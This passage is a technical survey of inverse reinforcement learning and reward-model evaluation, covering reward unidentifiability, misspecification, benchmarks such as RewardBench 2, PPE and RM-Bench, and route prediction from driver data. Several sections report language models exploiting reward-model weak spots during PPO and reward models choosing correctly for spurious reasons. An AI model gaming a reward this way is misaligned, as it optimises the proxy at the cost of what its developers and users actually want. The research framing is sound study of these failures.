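The anti-rational mouse loves water and hates food but always picks its worst plan, so it behaves like a rational mouse with the opposite preferences. In Armstrong and Mindermann's simpler version, the reward is 1 for whatever action the agent takes and 0 for every other action, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives the anti-rational pair.

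Testing in extra environments showed whether the mouse was seeking the door or the cheese, but it can't show whether the mouse is rational or anti-rational, because both kinds behave identically on every board. Held-out prediction can't distinguish them either, since the two models make the same forecasts everywhere. Choosing the wrong model therefore makes no difference to someone who only wants forecasts.

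Somebody who wants to help the mouse could do it great harm if they can't tell whether its reward is R or −R. A policy's regret under −R is the gap between its return and the worst possible return, both measured with R. The policy's regrets under R and −R add up to the full range from worst to best return, so at least one of them is half that range or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a more general 2017 proof by Everitt and colleagues that no policy can guarantee less than half of the maximum regret if any reward is possible.

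The natural objection is Occam's razor. A mouse that likes food and plans well seems a simpler explanation than one that hates food and plans perfectly badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of the object. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Applying a planner to its reward gives the policy. A program for any pair that fits is therefore nearly a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
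2. A program for the policy needs only a few more lines to become the indifferent pair, or the pair with a reward of 1 for every action taken. These empty explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
3. Two minus signs turn any pair into its reverse, so the true reward and its exact opposite have nearly the same complexity.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that, for humans, the pair we would consider reasonable is much more complex than the empty ones. It would have to include the exact size of every human bias. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair would also have to specify what counts as a mistake, which cultures and individuals disagree about. Armstrong and Mindermann describe these arguments as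 mostly qualitative.

The conjecture is the weakest part, but much of the conclusion holds without it, since the third step alone prevents simplicity from distinguishing a reward from its opposite. The conjecture would probably be false for a perfectly rational mouse, because "Food 10, puddle −4, take the best plan" may well be the shortest program for its policy, and the empty explanations would then be slightly longer. The measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and one could design a language to favour the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the proof to languages that can express steps such as a change of sign briefly. Simplicity still fails to identify the right reward when the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length.

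People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these normative assumptions. In their example, Alice holds a strong poker hand, Bob bets confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that he will win. An observer who could follow her reasoning step by step might be able to tell which it was. In practice we would watch her on other occasions, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that interpreting those occasions already relies on assumptions about people.

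### Behavioural models that are slightly wrong

Most researchers adopt a standard behavioural model. Skalse points out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology, so any usable model will be wrong to some degree. It therefore matters whether a small error in the model causes only a small error in the learned reward.

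Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which errors the standard models tolerate. One result, as summarised in *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), is that a researcher who wrongly assumes noisily optimal choice (with Q defined by optimal play afterwards) still identifies the best actions, provided that the agent takes a best action more often than any other. The researcher would therefore still identify the better of two routes if a mouse took it 60% of the time for some unmodelled reason, but not if the mouse took the worse route 70% of the time out of habit.

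Errors in the assumed discount factor or the assumed transitions are more dangerous. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the error in the reward with a STARC distance scaled from 0 to 1. They prove that either kind of error, however small, can leave the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. The result covers all the standard behavioural models and every environment in which actions make a difference.

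For example, suppose a mouse faces an electrified door with cheese behind it. The shock is worth −901, the cheese 1,000, and staying out 0. With γ = 0.9, going in has a return of −901 + 900 = −1, so the mouse slightly prefers to stay out. A researcher who knows the value of the cheese but assumes γ = 0.89 will infer a shock of −891, because −891 + 890 is also −1. A machine that plans with this inferred reward and the correct γ calculates a return of −891 + 900 = 9, so it goes in.

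The error in the shock's value is the error in γ times the value of the cheese, or 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. This reverses the decision only because a large penalty and a large reward nearly cancel. If the cheese were worth 5, the error would be 0.05 and would seldom matter. The theorem covers the worst case but does not establish how often real preferences are so finely balanced.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny difference in behaviour can correspond to opposite rewards. With β = 1, a mouse that values the left route 0.01 more than the right goes left 50.25% of the time, and a mouse with the opposite preference goes left 49.75% of the time. STARC ignores the scale of a reward, so it assigns these two rewards the maximum distance. Here that distance exaggerates the practical problem, because confusing the two mice hardly affects the forecasts and lowers either mouse's return by only 0.01.

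Studies of particular models and tasks agree with the worst-case theorems. Schwarzer and colleagues cite two in which various wrong behavioural models led to dramatically wrong rewards. They also cite a third, which shows that when actions are continuous, arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the reward's parameters.

### Good predictions from the wrong values

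A wrong behavioural model may still predict well, as Steinhardt and Evans explain in a 2017 essay. Machine learning is good at predicting the signals that researchers record, but this is weak evidence that a model's unobserved quantities are right. In IRL, these are the agent's preferences and beliefs, and quite different combinations of them can lead to similar actions.

Suppose food is worth 10, the puddle's penalty is 4 and β = 1, but the mouse often believes that something blocks the top row, so it wades on four walks in five. A researcher whose model leaves out false beliefs fits the penalty that makes wading 80% likely and gets 0.32. At the start square this model is perfectly calibrated, and its log loss of 0.50 is the lowest possible without knowing what the mouse believes on each walk. More walks of the same kind only make the researcher more certain of the wrong penalty.

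The model's error shows when the mouse's belief changes. If the researcher lets the mouse see that the top row is clear, the mouse will wade 9% of the time, but the model still predicts 80%. The model's log loss rises to 1.48, compared with a best possible 0.31. A test under changed conditions can therefore expose this kind of error, but only if the change affects whatever the model left out, which moving the food would not necessarily do.

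The essay also raises the concern that researchers often have only short-term data on each person. Knowing the person's entire policy would solve that problem but not Armstrong and Mindermann's, because they already assume that the researcher knows it.

### Learning from known rewards

One response to these results is to learn how behaviour depends on rewards instead of assuming it. This requires tasks in which the researcher knows the reward. Schwarzer and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Shah and colleagues, who trained a neural network to predict an agent's policy from its reward, including the agent's systematic mistakes. To infer an unknown reward, they adjusted the reward given to the network until the predicted policy matched the observed one. The method works only in environments small enough to list every state.

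Schwarzer and colleagues propose Supervised Reward Inference, which learns to map behaviour directly to reward without a behavioural model. Each training task comes with recordings of behaviour and a separate sample of states labelled with their rewards. One network condenses the recordings into a summary of the task, and another uses that summary to predict the reward of any state. Training reduces the average error of these predictions.

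The method came close to the maximum score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark for inferring rewards from flawed behaviour, and did well on simulated robot tasks such as reaching for a target. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data its inferences become as good as the behaviour allows, but this doesn't remove the ambiguity. If half of the training mice that take the detour have a penalty of 4 and half have a penalty of 8, a network trained on squared error will predict 6, which is wrong for all of them.

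The proof also requires the same kind of behaviour in training and in use. A method trained on mice that wrongly believe the top row is blocked would learn that a mouse may wade often even when the penalty is 4. It would then attribute a strong dislike of water to a well-informed mouse that wades because it hardly minds getting wet.

The approach answers Armstrong and Mindermann because the labels supply the agents' goals in the training tasks, which behaviour can't. Someone has to know those goals. An experimenter can tell people what to aim for and pay them for it, and can then fairly safely assume that this is their goal. The method also depends on a less safe assumption, that people make the same mistakes when they pursue their own ends.

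### Limits on how badly an agent does

Another approach makes weak assumptions and accepts a set of rewards as the answer. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume only a limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. The set contains every reward consistent with that limit. With several demonstrators, the answer is the set of rewards consistent with all of their limits.

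Suppose that food is worth 10 and two mice share an unknown penalty c for wading. One mouse always wades, and the researcher declares that its return falls short of the best possible by at most 1. Wading returns 9 − c and the detour returns 7.29, so the shortfall is 7.29 − (9 − c) and c is at most 2.71. The other mouse always takes the detour, and the researcher declares that its shortfall is at most 0.5, so c is at least 1.21. Together the two mice confine c to a fairly narrow range, even though neither has to be optimal and the researcher needs no formula for how mice make mistakes.

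Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of possible rewards. They also prove that this set can approach the one an optimal demonstrator would have given, even if no actual demonstrator is close to optimal. The demonstrators must vary enough that, for every seriously wrong reward, at least one demonstrator's limit excludes it. Two standard methods that fit one reward to all the demonstrations can keep a constant error on data where the new method's error becomes arbitrarily small.

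All this depends on the declared limits. If the true penalty is 4, the wading mouse falls 2.29 short of its best return, so a declared limit of 1 excludes the true penalty. A limit high enough to avoid this may exclude very little. The limits also rule out the anti-rational mouse, which falls as far short of its best return as possible, so they are a modest normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Even with correct limits, the set includes rewards that are the same everywhere, so Kim and colleagues need further rules to choose a useful reward from it.

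### What an agent will do somewhere new

An agent can be unpredictable even when its reward is known and it is perfectly rational. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, study an AI system that always makes the decision it expects to be best by a measure the observer can record. The observer has also seen the effects of each decision in the training environment, and the AI's beliefs about those effects are correct. But the observer doesn't know how the AI believes the world works beyond that environment.

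Bellot and colleagues define two degrees of predictability for an AI in a new environment. An AI is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because some other decision is better under every set of beliefs that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one. When there are only two decisions, the two definitions are equivalent.

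Their first theorem covers changes that set a variable to a fixed value for everyone. For each decision, the data allow a range of possible average results. The observer finds the bottom of the range by using the recorded results for cases that already had the new value and counting all other cases as complete failures, and finds the top by counting those other cases as complete successes. The AI is weakly predictable exactly when the bottom of one decision's range lies above the top of another's. Otherwise, two sets of beliefs fit everything the observer has seen but favour different decisions.

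In their medical example, an AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 for five equally common types of patient. The observer sees only overall frequencies, but the frequencies are consistent with this table:

| Patient type | Blood pressure level | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---:|---|---|
| A | 1 | fails | works |
| B | 0 | fails | works |
| C | 0 | works | fails |
| D | 1 | works | works |
| E | 0 | fails | fails |

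Now a second drug sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. Types A and D were already at level 1, so their results don't change. Treatment 1 works for both types, which make up 40% of all patients, and treatment 0 works only for type D, which makes up 20%. The other 60% are types B, C and E, which nobody has observed at level 1. The success rate of treatment 1 could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and that of treatment 0 anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

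An observer can rule out the AI choosing one treatment only if the other has an advantage above zero even in its worst case. Treatment 1's worst-case advantage over treatment 0 is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and treatment 0's over treatment 1 is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues give two sets of beliefs that match all the data. Under one, treatment 1 works for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%, so the AI chooses treatment 1. Under the other, treatment 1 works for 40% and treatment 0 for 80%, so it chooses treatment 0.

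The outcome would be different if the new setting were more familiar. Suppose 80% of patients already had level 1, and treatment 1 worked for all of them and treatment 0 for half of them. Treatment 1 would then succeed at least 80% of the time and treatment 0 at most 60%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose treatment 1.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions one at a time in the original example. The table gives the worst-case advantage of each treatment, where −1 means that the data reveal nothing:

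| What the observer can assume | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct beliefs about the training environment | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| Beliefs off by at most 0.1 (total variation) | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The AI pursues its own measure of health, which counts at least 90% of recorded successes as successes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way, but 90% of patients now have level 1 | −0.55 | −1.00 |
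| Blood pressure changes in an unknown way, and nothing else is known | −1.00 | −1.00 |

The last row holds for any data. If the AI knows only that something about a variable will change, but not how, past behaviour can't rule out any decision.

These limits apply to an observer who knows only that the AI's view of the world fits the data. Many of the beliefs this allows would be odd for a medical system to hold, and an observer willing to exclude them can predict more. The bounds tighten, for example, if the AI knows that a recorded variable such as age accounts for any hidden link between blood pressure and recovery. They also tighten if the observer has watched the AI in other environments where experimenters had already fixed some of the relevant variables.

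## Reward model benchmarks built from human preferences

Nobody knows the true reward of a chatbot's answer, so developers train a reward model to score answers. This is usually a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. It learns from pairs of answers in which a person or program has marked the better one, typically through the Bradley-Terry formula. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

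The standard test uses pairs of answers to prompts that the reward model has not seen. The model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred answer above the rejected one.

### What the items contain

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues built one of the main benchmarks, *RewardBench 2* (2025), from 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions people had typed to chatbots. Most prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, and the reward model gets the point only if it scores the good answer highest. Guessing therefore gets 25%, compared with 50% on a benchmark that pairs one good answer with one bad one.

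| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the bad answers | What settles the label |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | factual errors, some of them planted | two language models agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | they break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | a checking program |
| Maths | 183 | the result is wrong | a majority vote among models, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | they comply where they should refuse | written criteria, then a manual check |
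| Focus | 495 | they answer a slightly different question | how the answers were produced |
| Ties | 102 | they are wrong, but several other answers are right | a manual check |

Ties items are scored differently because they have more than one right answer. For "Name a color of the rainbow", a good reward model should rank all seven colors above every wrong answer without strongly favouring red over green. The Ties score therefore also depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The final result is the plain average of the six domain scores, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

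Few of these labels record human preferences. Malik and colleagues favoured labels based on correctness because human preferences are subjective, so their benchmark mostly measures whether a reward model identifies a correct, relevant or safe answer.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), which contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on answers from 20 models. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one. The most accurate reward model listed matched 66.6% of the votes, excluding ties, and a group of language models acting as judges matched 68.6%.

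A second part of PPE tests whether reward models can identify correct answers. It uses problems with checkable solutions and 32 answers to each from the same language model, so the mistakes occur naturally. Frick and colleagues had each reward model choose the answer it scored highest from increasingly large groups of answers. A larger group is more likely to include a correct answer, but also more likely to include a wrong one that the reward model scores highly. On a set of programming problems, many reward models began to choose worse answers as the number of answers grew.

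*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models miss small errors or prefer a showy style. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer explaining that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47, and a longer version with the same mistake scored 4.66. Accuracy gives the model full credit for ranking the correct answer above the shorter wrong one, although under the Bradley-Terry formula a lead of 0.01 means a preference probability of only 50.25%.

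For every prompt, RM-Bench has a right and a wrong answer, each in three styles (short, long, and long with headings and lists), which makes nine comparisons. In the easy ones the right answer has the more elaborate style, in the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the wrong answer is more elaborate. An average over all nine doesn't show whether a model is biased towards one style. The reward model with the best overall average scored 89.0% on the easy comparisons, 74.7% on the normal ones and 46.6% on the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. On hard maths comparisons it scored 28.4%. Another model had the reverse pattern, with 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, so it seems to have favoured plain answers.

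### From accuracy to a trained language model

Developers want a high score on such a benchmark because they expect a reward model that scores well to produce a better language model. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, call that link "under-explored". Its strength depends a good deal on how developers use the reward model.

The least demanding use of a reward model is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N answers, the reward model picks one, and the language model doesn't change. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models this way, with 16 answers per prompt, on seven sets of tasks such as maths, programming and general knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87. This is encouraging, but the two tests are very similar, since choosing the best of 16 finished answers is much like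 the benchmark's task of choosing the best of four.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, uses the reward model more heavily. The language model repeatedly generates answers and is trained towards those the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, each time training a version of Tulu 3, an open model that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO.

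Twelve of the 17 reward models started from a Tulu model and learned from prompts like those used in PPO. The researchers made three of these deliberately bad by training them on data with flipped preferences. The other five reward models started from a different model or learned from different prompts. The table shows some models from each group.

| Reward model | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
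|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matched to Tulu, highest scorer | 68.5 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Matched, second-lowest of the good ones | 55.5 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Matched, lowest of the good ones | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Matched, flipped preferences, best | 41.4 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Matched, flipped preferences, worst | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Different starting model, highest scorer | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Different training prompts, lowest scorer | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

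The nine good matched reward models have benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, but their PPO results all lie between 59.5 and 60.7. The model with the best PPO result has the second-lowest benchmark score, so choosing the highest scorer would have missed it. Across these nine models, the published figures give a correlation with the benchmark of 0.71 for best-of-16 and −0.26 for PPO. With so few models and such small differences in the PPO results, the negative correlation is not evidence that a higher benchmark score makes PPO results worse.

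Adding the three deliberately bad models raises the PPO correlation to 0.88. A benchmark can therefore have a high correlation because it detects terrible reward models, even if it doesn't help in choosing among decent ones. Malik and colleagues describe the benchmark as a rough signal at the low end, after which PPO results level off. Some of the levelling may come from their procedure, since they tried various training settings and reported the best intermediate version of each language model, which would hide any decline late in training.

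The five mismatched reward models are more worrying for anyone choosing from a leaderboard. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores of all 17 started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, but their PPO results were only 54.5 to 56.4, barely above Tulu's 54.1 without PPO. Within the mismatched group, the benchmark ranks the models in the same order as their best-of-16 results but in exactly the reverse order of their PPO results. The same reward models also did well on RM-Bench and PPE, so the problem isn't limited to one benchmark. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

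Unlike best-of-N selection, PPO changes which answers the reward model scores. Answers that are rare in the test set can become common during training, as in the error-regret mismatch described earlier. Kim, Kang and colleagues also report in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of optimised language models.

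Frick and colleagues found a stronger link, using a different training method and human judges. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For each of nine reward models, they labelled the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as chosen and another as rejected. The researchers then trained a separate copy of the language model on each set of pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes chosen answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. They put the nine copies on Chatbot Arena for six days and collected 12,190 votes on these and three unmodified models.

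The original language model scored 1178 on the site's scale, and the nine copies ranged from 1172 to 1216. Five scored above the original and four slightly below it, even though all nine reward models were popular and had done well on the first RewardBench. The reward models that scored higher on that benchmark tended to produce worse language models.

Accuracy on PPE's human votes was a much better predictor, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's success at ranking the 20 chatbots overall had almost no predictive value. Frick and colleagues suggest that this ranking is too coarse a measure. A reward model can put the chatbots in the right order while misjudging many individual answers, which are what training depends on. They also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted the outcome better than its average score did, perhaps because a language model can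 exploit any weak spot.

The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain. With nine reward models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and accuracy was the best of many measures tried on the same nine. In this form of DPO, the reward model also never scores text that the language model writes after training begins. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may require different qualities in a reward model. Liu and colleagues used PPO to validate RM-Bench and found a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07), but from only four reward models.

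### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Some newer reward models write out a judgement before choosing between two answers, so evaluators can check their reasons as well as their choices. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of somebody who froze during a presentation and gets two replies, one kind and one clinical. The reward model correctly picks the kind reply, but does so because it has bullet points. A language model trained on such judgements may learn to use bullet points instead of being kind.

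Lai and colleagues compared two reward models with nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks. Spurious correctness is the share of a model's correct choices where its reasons don't match a reference explanation. The RewardBench 2 figures here are for pairs, so they can't be compared with the best-of-four scores above.

| Benchmark | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B, RRM-32B | Spurious correctness: Qwen3-14B, RRM-32B |
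|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1%, 74.7% | 40.0%, 59.0% |
| RewardBench 2 (pairs) | 87.9%, 88.5% | 20.1%, 36.7% |
| PPE, human votes | 65.2%, 65.1% | 36.9%, 62.4% |

Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B each served as the judge in training the same smaller language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the language model's performance on outside tests kept improving with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. A developer could not have predicted the collapse from the accuracy figures.

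The proposed replacement for accuracy is a fidelity score, the share of all pairs where both the choice and the reasons are right. RRM-32B chooses correctly on 74.7% of HelpSteer3 pairs, but its reasons are wrong in 59.0% of those, so its fidelity is about 31%. Across seven reward models, fidelity had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the trained language model's performance, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy.

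That contrast depends heavily on the one collapse. Without RRM-32B, the published scores of the other six give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for fidelity. Fidelity is still the better predictor, and developers would most like to foresee a collapse, but accuracy had some predictive value for the other six. Lower fidelity also did not always lead to a worse language model. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B further on labels alone, its fidelity on HelpSteer3 fell from 44.5% to 40.1%, but the language model trained with it did slightly better than before (59.4 against 59.1).

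The reference explanations are another weak point. Google's Gemini-3-Pro wrote them and also judged whether other models' reasons matched. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that people can prefer the same answer for several good reasons, yet a reward model that gave an unusual but valid reason would count as wrong. They respond that the strongest models mostly agree with the references. That could mean that the reasons are objective, or that strong language models tend to explain things alike.

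### Whose preferences

PPE's 16,038 votes come from 6,120 people, who cast fewer than three votes each on average. Frick and colleagues count this as a strength because it keeps the benchmark from reflecting any one person's taste. But with so few votes per person, the benchmark can't be used to test whether a reward model predicts any one person's preferences.

A model can fit a group without fitting anyone in it, as with the two mice that always take opposite routes. If six raters in ten always prefer a short answer and four always prefer a long one, a reward model fitted to all their votes can be right at most 60% of the time, and a language model trained to maximise that reward will write short answers for everybody. Disagreement of this kind probably explains some of the gap between 68.6% and 100% on PPE's votes, but it is hard to say how much with so few votes per person.

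*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on what individual users want. Its 2,830 questions each come from a different user, in a dataset that also records what that user wanted the answer to cover. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covers those points and another that avoids them. The reward model has to prefer the first.

Five annotators rated all the answers from 1 to 5. On questions about society and culture, the preferred answers averaged 4.93 for meeting the user's wishes, against 1.49 for the rejected ones. Ma and colleagues conclude that preferred and rejected answers differ only in personal fit. That is a little too strong, since the preferred answers also scored higher for general helpfulness (4.97 against 4.30).

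The most accurate reward model, Gemini-3-Flash, scored between 72% and 76% in the three subject areas. When it was given the list of what the user wanted, it scored between 98% and 99%, so the items are solvable. By default, the reward models are given no information about the user, so their scores above 50% must come from wishes that most people share, from general quality, or from style. Simple classifiers that used only the frequency of words like "the" and "of" reached 61% to 65% after training on such answer pairs. But rewording all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 percentage points, which suggests that they did not depend on particular phrases.

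Giving users' earlier questions directly to ordinary reward models lowered their accuracy. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of what the user probably wanted, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. The questions evidently contain useful information that ordinary reward models can't extract on their own.

Ma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how well a language model serves these users after best-of-16 selection or PPO. Another language model scored the results against each user's list. Before either method was applied, the average score was 0.136.

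| Reward model | Mean accuracy | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| InternLM2, 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork V2, 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork V2, 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork V2, 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The most accurate reward model also gives the best results in use, but the least accurate one ranks second in both columns. PPO training with the least accurate one more than doubled the starting model's score, while training with two reward models that were over ten points more accurate made the language model worse. These runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, which makes it easier for the language model to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

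Reward models' accuracy on Ma and colleagues' personalised benchmark has a rank correlation of 0.26 with their performance in best-of-16 sampling and 0.37 with their performance in PPO. Two older personalised benchmarks did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14, and Ma and colleagues call their own a faithful predictor. But with only six reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They point out that each accuracy is measured on roughly a thousand items per subject area, which makes the individual accuracies precise but doesn't increase the number of models being ranked.

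Personalized RewardBench comes closer than the other benchmarks to testing individual preferences, but no user chose between the two answers being compared. The labels are based on what each user wanted to know. Each user appears only once, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a reward model can predict a person's next choice from their earlier ones.

### What a rater is comparing

Learning a reward from a single rater's choices would still require a model of the rater's behaviour. In the usual model, used by Christiano and colleagues, the rater compares two clips by the total reward collected in each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people judge clips by something other than this total. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and ends just before the crash, and another shows a car escaping with a scrape.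 The first has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

They propose that people judge how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible decisions. For a single move with a certain outcome, the shortfall is

V*(s) − (r + γ V*(s′))

V* is the best return available from a state, r is the reward for the move, and s and s′ are the states before and after it. The clip's regret is the sum of the shortfalls, and the logistic function turns the difference in regret between two clips into a probability.

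Two clips of the mouse start in the top left corner. In one it moves right, towards the food, and in the other it goes back down to the start. Both moves have a reward of 0, so the usual model predicts a 50:50 split. Moving right has no regret because it is the best move available. Going back has a regret of 8.1 − 0.9 × 7.29 = 1.54, so the regret model predicts that a rater will prefer the move to the right 82% of the time.

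The choice of preference model also affects what a researcher can learn from the answers. Adding 2 to the reward for every move raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the usual model predicts the same preferences. But the mouse would then do best by never reaching the food, because wandering forever returns 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20 and the detour returns only 14.2. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of preferences based on regret always leads to a reward with the right optimal policies, and that preferences based on totals sometimes don't.

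Knox and colleagues then collected preferences from people in a grid world. The regret model predicted these choices better than the usual model did, and the rewards learned with it led to policies that fitted people's preferences better. A simulated teacher could not have supplied this evidence about how people choose. The regret model assumes that raters recognise good decisions when they see them, which is less likely in tasks they don't know well. It also assumes that they judge the decision and not the luck, so they would call buying a lottery ticket a bad decision even if the ticket won. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how the researcher asks.

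"Regret" has two meanings in this field. It is usually a test score, which Wen and colleagues call "policy regret", but Knox and colleagues use it as part of a theory about the rater. In their sense, the mouse's step back has a regret of 1.54 to the rater even if nobody has learned a reward or trained a machine.

The two preference models agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if each word counts as a move. The finding therefore matters more for short clips of behaviour, such as those from robotics and games, than for benchmarks that compare finished answers.

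## Predicting the held-out behaviour of people and animals

Researchers can test learned rewards on held-out data from navigation apps, driving simulators and laboratory mazes, which provide long sequences of decisions by people and animals.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

In an early test of this kind, Ziebart and colleagues collected 12 weeks of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles and about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They fitted their models to a fifth of the rest and kept the other 7,403 trips for testing.

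Their decision process had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and the actions were the turns from one segment to the next. They assumed that drivers weigh 22 features of a route, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and that the weights don't depend on the destination. A reward learned from trips to the airport can then predict a trip to the station.

Each model received the start and end of a trip and had to predict the route in between.

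| Model | Distance shared with the real route | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Noisy choice at each junction | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Noisy choice between whole routes | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum margin method looks for a reward under which the drivers' routes beat the alternatives by as much as possible. The last two rows are the models that differ on the three equal paths. The whole-route model did best on every measure. Its log probability was 1.06 higher than the junction model's, so it typically gave the driver's real route about 2.9 times as much probability. The paper is inconsistent about whether the log probabilities come from training trips or test trips. With 22 weights and about 1,850 training trips, the training and test figures should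 be close.

Much of this behaviour was easy to predict. The fastest-route rule used no data on the drivers' choices, yet its routes shared 72.38% of the distance with their real routes. The best learned reward raised that overlap by 6.4 percentage points.

All 25 drivers share one fitted reward, which Ziebart and colleagues call a "collective utility function". The test therefore doesn't show how well the reward predicts any particular driver. The comparison also doesn't include a model that learns to predict turns without fitting a reward.

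### Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to the worldwide road network, with 200 million states. They used 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation, all from a two-week period. They split the data by date, so the training and test trips took place on different days. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches the user's whole route.

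For car trips worldwide, predicting that people would take the fastest route was correct 38.9% of the time. Hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.8%, and the learned reward reached 49.6%. The paper's headline improvement of 15.9% is relative to the hand-tuned penalties, a rise of 6.8 percentage points. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, in a smaller set of test cities, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 55.6%.

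The choice of IRL algorithm had little to do with this. In the test cities, the paper's new algorithm was correct on 50.30% of car trips and the next best on 50.07%. The form of the reward mattered much more:

| Reward (new algorithm, car trips in the test cities) | Parameters worldwide | Correct routes | Log loss per route |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 3.93 |
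| Neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% | 3.59 |
| A separate value for every link in the network | 360 million | 49.3% | 26.75 |
| Neural network plus separate values | 360 million | 50.3% | 2.88 |

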